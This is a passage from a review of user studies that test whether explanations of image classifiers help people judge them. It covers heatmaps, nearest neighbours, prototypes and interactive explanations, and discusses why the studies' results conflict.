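The metrics did not consistently track users' performance. In the guided backpropagation group, users' estimates were about 4.3 percentage points further off when the deletion score was 0.1 worse, as one would hope. But in the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, people did better on classes whose maps were less stable under small changes to the image. A few unusual classes could have produced some of these patterns, because the study used only 12 classes and its statistical model allowed for differences between people but not for unusual classes.

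Colin and colleagues, by contrast, found a weak and possibly negative relationship between deletion scores and utility. The two results are compatible because Colin and colleagues compared methods with each other, whereas Kares and colleagues compared classes within a method. A low deletion score could therefore help identify LIME's most useful maps even if it doesn't help someone decide whether to use LIME.

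In both this study and that of Zhang and colleagues, participants saw LIME's explanations as heatmaps. The results therefore provide little evidence about what people learn from a proxy shown as a formula, a tree or a list of rules. A proxy's main advantage is that one can measure its fidelity, but neither experiment tested whether knowing the fidelity helps people decide when to rely on the proxy.

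### Neighbours that make errors look more correct

The 6 misread as a 0 and its three neighbouring zeros come from a user study of twin systems by Kenny, Quinn and Keane. According to Ford and colleagues, participants saw 24 correct and 6 incorrect classifications of handwritten digits and rated how correct and how reasonable each one was. When shown neighbours from the twin, participants rated the errors as more correct, and sometimes as more reasonable, but their ratings of correct answers and their trust in the system did not change. Kenny, Quinn and Keane suspected that people would not trust a system with a 20% error rate, however its decisions were explained.

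Ford and colleagues therefore varied the error rate. Their first experiment, with 165 people, used rates of 3%, 30% and 60%, and their second, with 184 people, used 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%. Half of the conditions showed each digit with its three neighbours, while the others showed three unrelated digits with labels so that the pages looked alike. The table gives average ratings of correctness from 1 to 5.

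| | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Errors, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Correct answers, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

Both differences for errors are statistically significant, but the difference for correct answers is not. The neighbours had no significant effect on trust, which depended on the error rate. In the first experiment, trust dropped sharply between 3% and 30% errors and hardly changed after that. In the second, people who saw 4% errors rated the whole system as more correct than people who saw 12% or more. The network was right about 99% of the time, and the researchers had collected its mistakes from several runs. People's trust therefore reflected the sample they saw, which matters for anyone who judges a network by looking through a collection of its errors.

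Ford and colleagues found that showing people the neighbours raised their ratings of how correct the network's errors were, but did not reliably change their ratings of how reasonable the errors were in either experiment. This looks more like people excusing the errors than understanding them. Someone who understood why the network misread the 6 as a 0 would still consider the answer wrong, since the digit is a 6 whatever the training data contain. We would therefore expect understanding to raise ratings of reasonableness and leave ratings of correctness unchanged.

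The effect was mild, however. The average rating of errors stayed below 2, so people still considered them wrong. Seeing more errors had a larger effect, raising the average rating from 1.23 at an error rate of 3% to 1.93 at 30%. Ford and colleagues also suspect that people interpret "reasonable" so differently that the rating may miss a real change. A prediction test would be more informative. After seeing the three zeros, people could say which of several new sixes the network would misread.

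### When people cannot check the answer

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits, so they could recognise an error without help. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) repeated the task with Kannada numerals, from a script used in southern India. The 96 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, Britain or Ireland, judged 21 familiar digits and 21 Kannada ones, each shown with three neighbours from a twin system. The network had misclassified nine of the 21 in each set. Participants also saw a labelled average image of every numeral beforehand.

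| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Rated correctness of errors, out of 5 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Rated helpfulness of neighbours for errors, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the Kannada errors, yet rated the neighbours shown with those errors as moderately helpful. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, even though Kannada was unfamiliar to them. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts.

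Ford and Keane attribute the difference to knowledge of how much a numeral can vary. An English reader knows that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2. Someone who doesn't know Kannada can see that the query resembles its neighbours, but can't tell whether the small difference makes it another numeral. Neighbours show similar cases, but this task requires knowing where the boundary between classes lies. A neighbour from the class the network rejected might help more.

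Ford and Keane also conclude that the neighbours did not improve people's ability to spot unfamiliar errors. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every participant saw neighbours and there was no comparison group without them.

### Heatmaps against nearest neighbours

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) directly compared heatmaps with similar training images. In the study, 320 people saw photographs with the label a 34-layer ResNet had given each one and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the region that best preserves the class score) or a detector of conspicuous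 objects that did not use the classifier.

One set of photographs covered everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other covered only dog breeds. In each set, a third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the label was right.

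| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and conspicuous objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, neighbours and Extremal Perturbation were both significantly worse than confidence alone.

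The neighbours always came from the predicted class, so they could reveal an error only by looking different from the query. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, and people could see the mismatch. When it confused a mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked almost the same as the query, and people without expert knowledge accepted the label. English readers had the same difficulty with Kannada.

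Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, weighting their results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people shown confidence scores 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps up to 88.8%. But heatmaps that ignored the classifier also beat the rule by at least about six points, so much of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the main object, which does not require explaining the network. On dog breeds, people shown confidence scores did worse than the rule's 81.1%, with or without a heatmap, while people shown neighbours reached 82.9%.

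Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups are too small to establish the size of the difference. Neither group did clearly better than the lay participants, so knowing how Grad-CAM works may not help people decide whether a label is right.

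Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people made better judgements when heatmaps located the object well. The correlations between three localisation measures and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22. A map can cover a bird perfectly whether or not the network has named the species correctly.

### Heatmaps against prototypes

People who recognise the animal may judge a label without using the explanation. To prevent this, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the class names and, in much of the study, used bird species that few people know. The study, which had nearly 1,000 participants, compared Grad-CAM with three networks that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it in a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree.

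In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore gave people some useful information, but far less than their confidence suggested.

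People still valued having explanations. They wanted a network without them to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it. These figures measure preference, not how much the explanations improved their decisions.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the design of HIVE is unfair to prototypes. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and such ratings vary greatly between people. They also saw the prototypes separated by class and without their activation values, although the network combines all of this in its calculation. Colin and colleagues make a related objection to simplifying some explanations for a comparison, because complexity can itself make an explanation hard to use.

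Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations to make them manageable for participants. The ProtoPNet they tested has 2,000 prototypes and shows ten for a single prediction, each with a source image, a heatmap, a score and a weight. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. The results are therefore evidence about the simplified explanations. The full versions might contain enough information to identify more errors, but few people would read them in full.

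### Explanations that people can adjust

People often complain that visual explanations show too much information at once, and interaction might reduce this problem. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 people who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. Each person tried a heatmap, a list of concepts and a set of prototypes for a bird classifier. Every explanation came in a static version and three interactive ones. One interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts, and another had an overlay that named the part of the bird under the cursor. The third had menus that let people edit the bird, for instance by turning a red wing blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

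People preferred the overlays to the static versions and to the editable birds. Half found editing overwhelming, because six menus with two options each allow 64 birds, and one edit could change several parts of the explanation. But 20 of the 24 thought editing helped them understand the model's reasoning, and six used it to correct a misreading of the static concept list. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and put it back before trying another, as an experimenter would. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time.

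The version people enjoyed most was therefore not the one that let them test their ideas. Ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions, though 24 people may be too few to detect a difference. The researchers also used mock-up explanations, so the study shows how people use such tools, but not whether they learn the truth about a real network.

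### Why the results conflict

The results conflict most clearly within the study by Nguyen and colleagues. For dog breeds, neighbours gave the best results on ordinary photographs and nearly the worst on the mixed test set. The share of wrong labels probably explains much of this difference, since most of the network's labels are right on ordinary photographs but two thirds were wrong in the mixed set. They also found that people tended to accept more labels when they saw explanations, except for heatmaps that ignored the classifier.

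Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong. If 80% of the labels are right, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If only a third are right, it falls by about 3.3 points. People have learned nothing in either case, so average accuracy can't show whether they understand more or are just more willing to agree. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept right labels and how often they reject wrong ones, as Ford and Keane did for the digits.

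How much an explanation helps also depends on what people already know. Neighbours helped with everyday objects, where people could see that a retrieved image did not match. They helped less with catching errors in dog breeds or Kannada numerals, where people could not judge which differences mattered. Grad-CAM helped people discover that a classifier relied on the background, which anyone can recognise, but not how it told one fox from another. The graduates who studied LIME and Grad-CAM maps of ordinary ImageNet classes still had difficulty, despite their technical training.

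The studies also set different tasks. Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict the network's output, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the output was right, and Ford and colleagues asked how correct it seemed. Someone who has learned that a classifier relies on snow can predict its output without knowing a wolf from a husky, but has to identify the animal to judge whether the output is right. If a map helps people predict outputs but not judge them, it may still have explained the network correctly, and the people may have lacked the knowledge to identify the animal.
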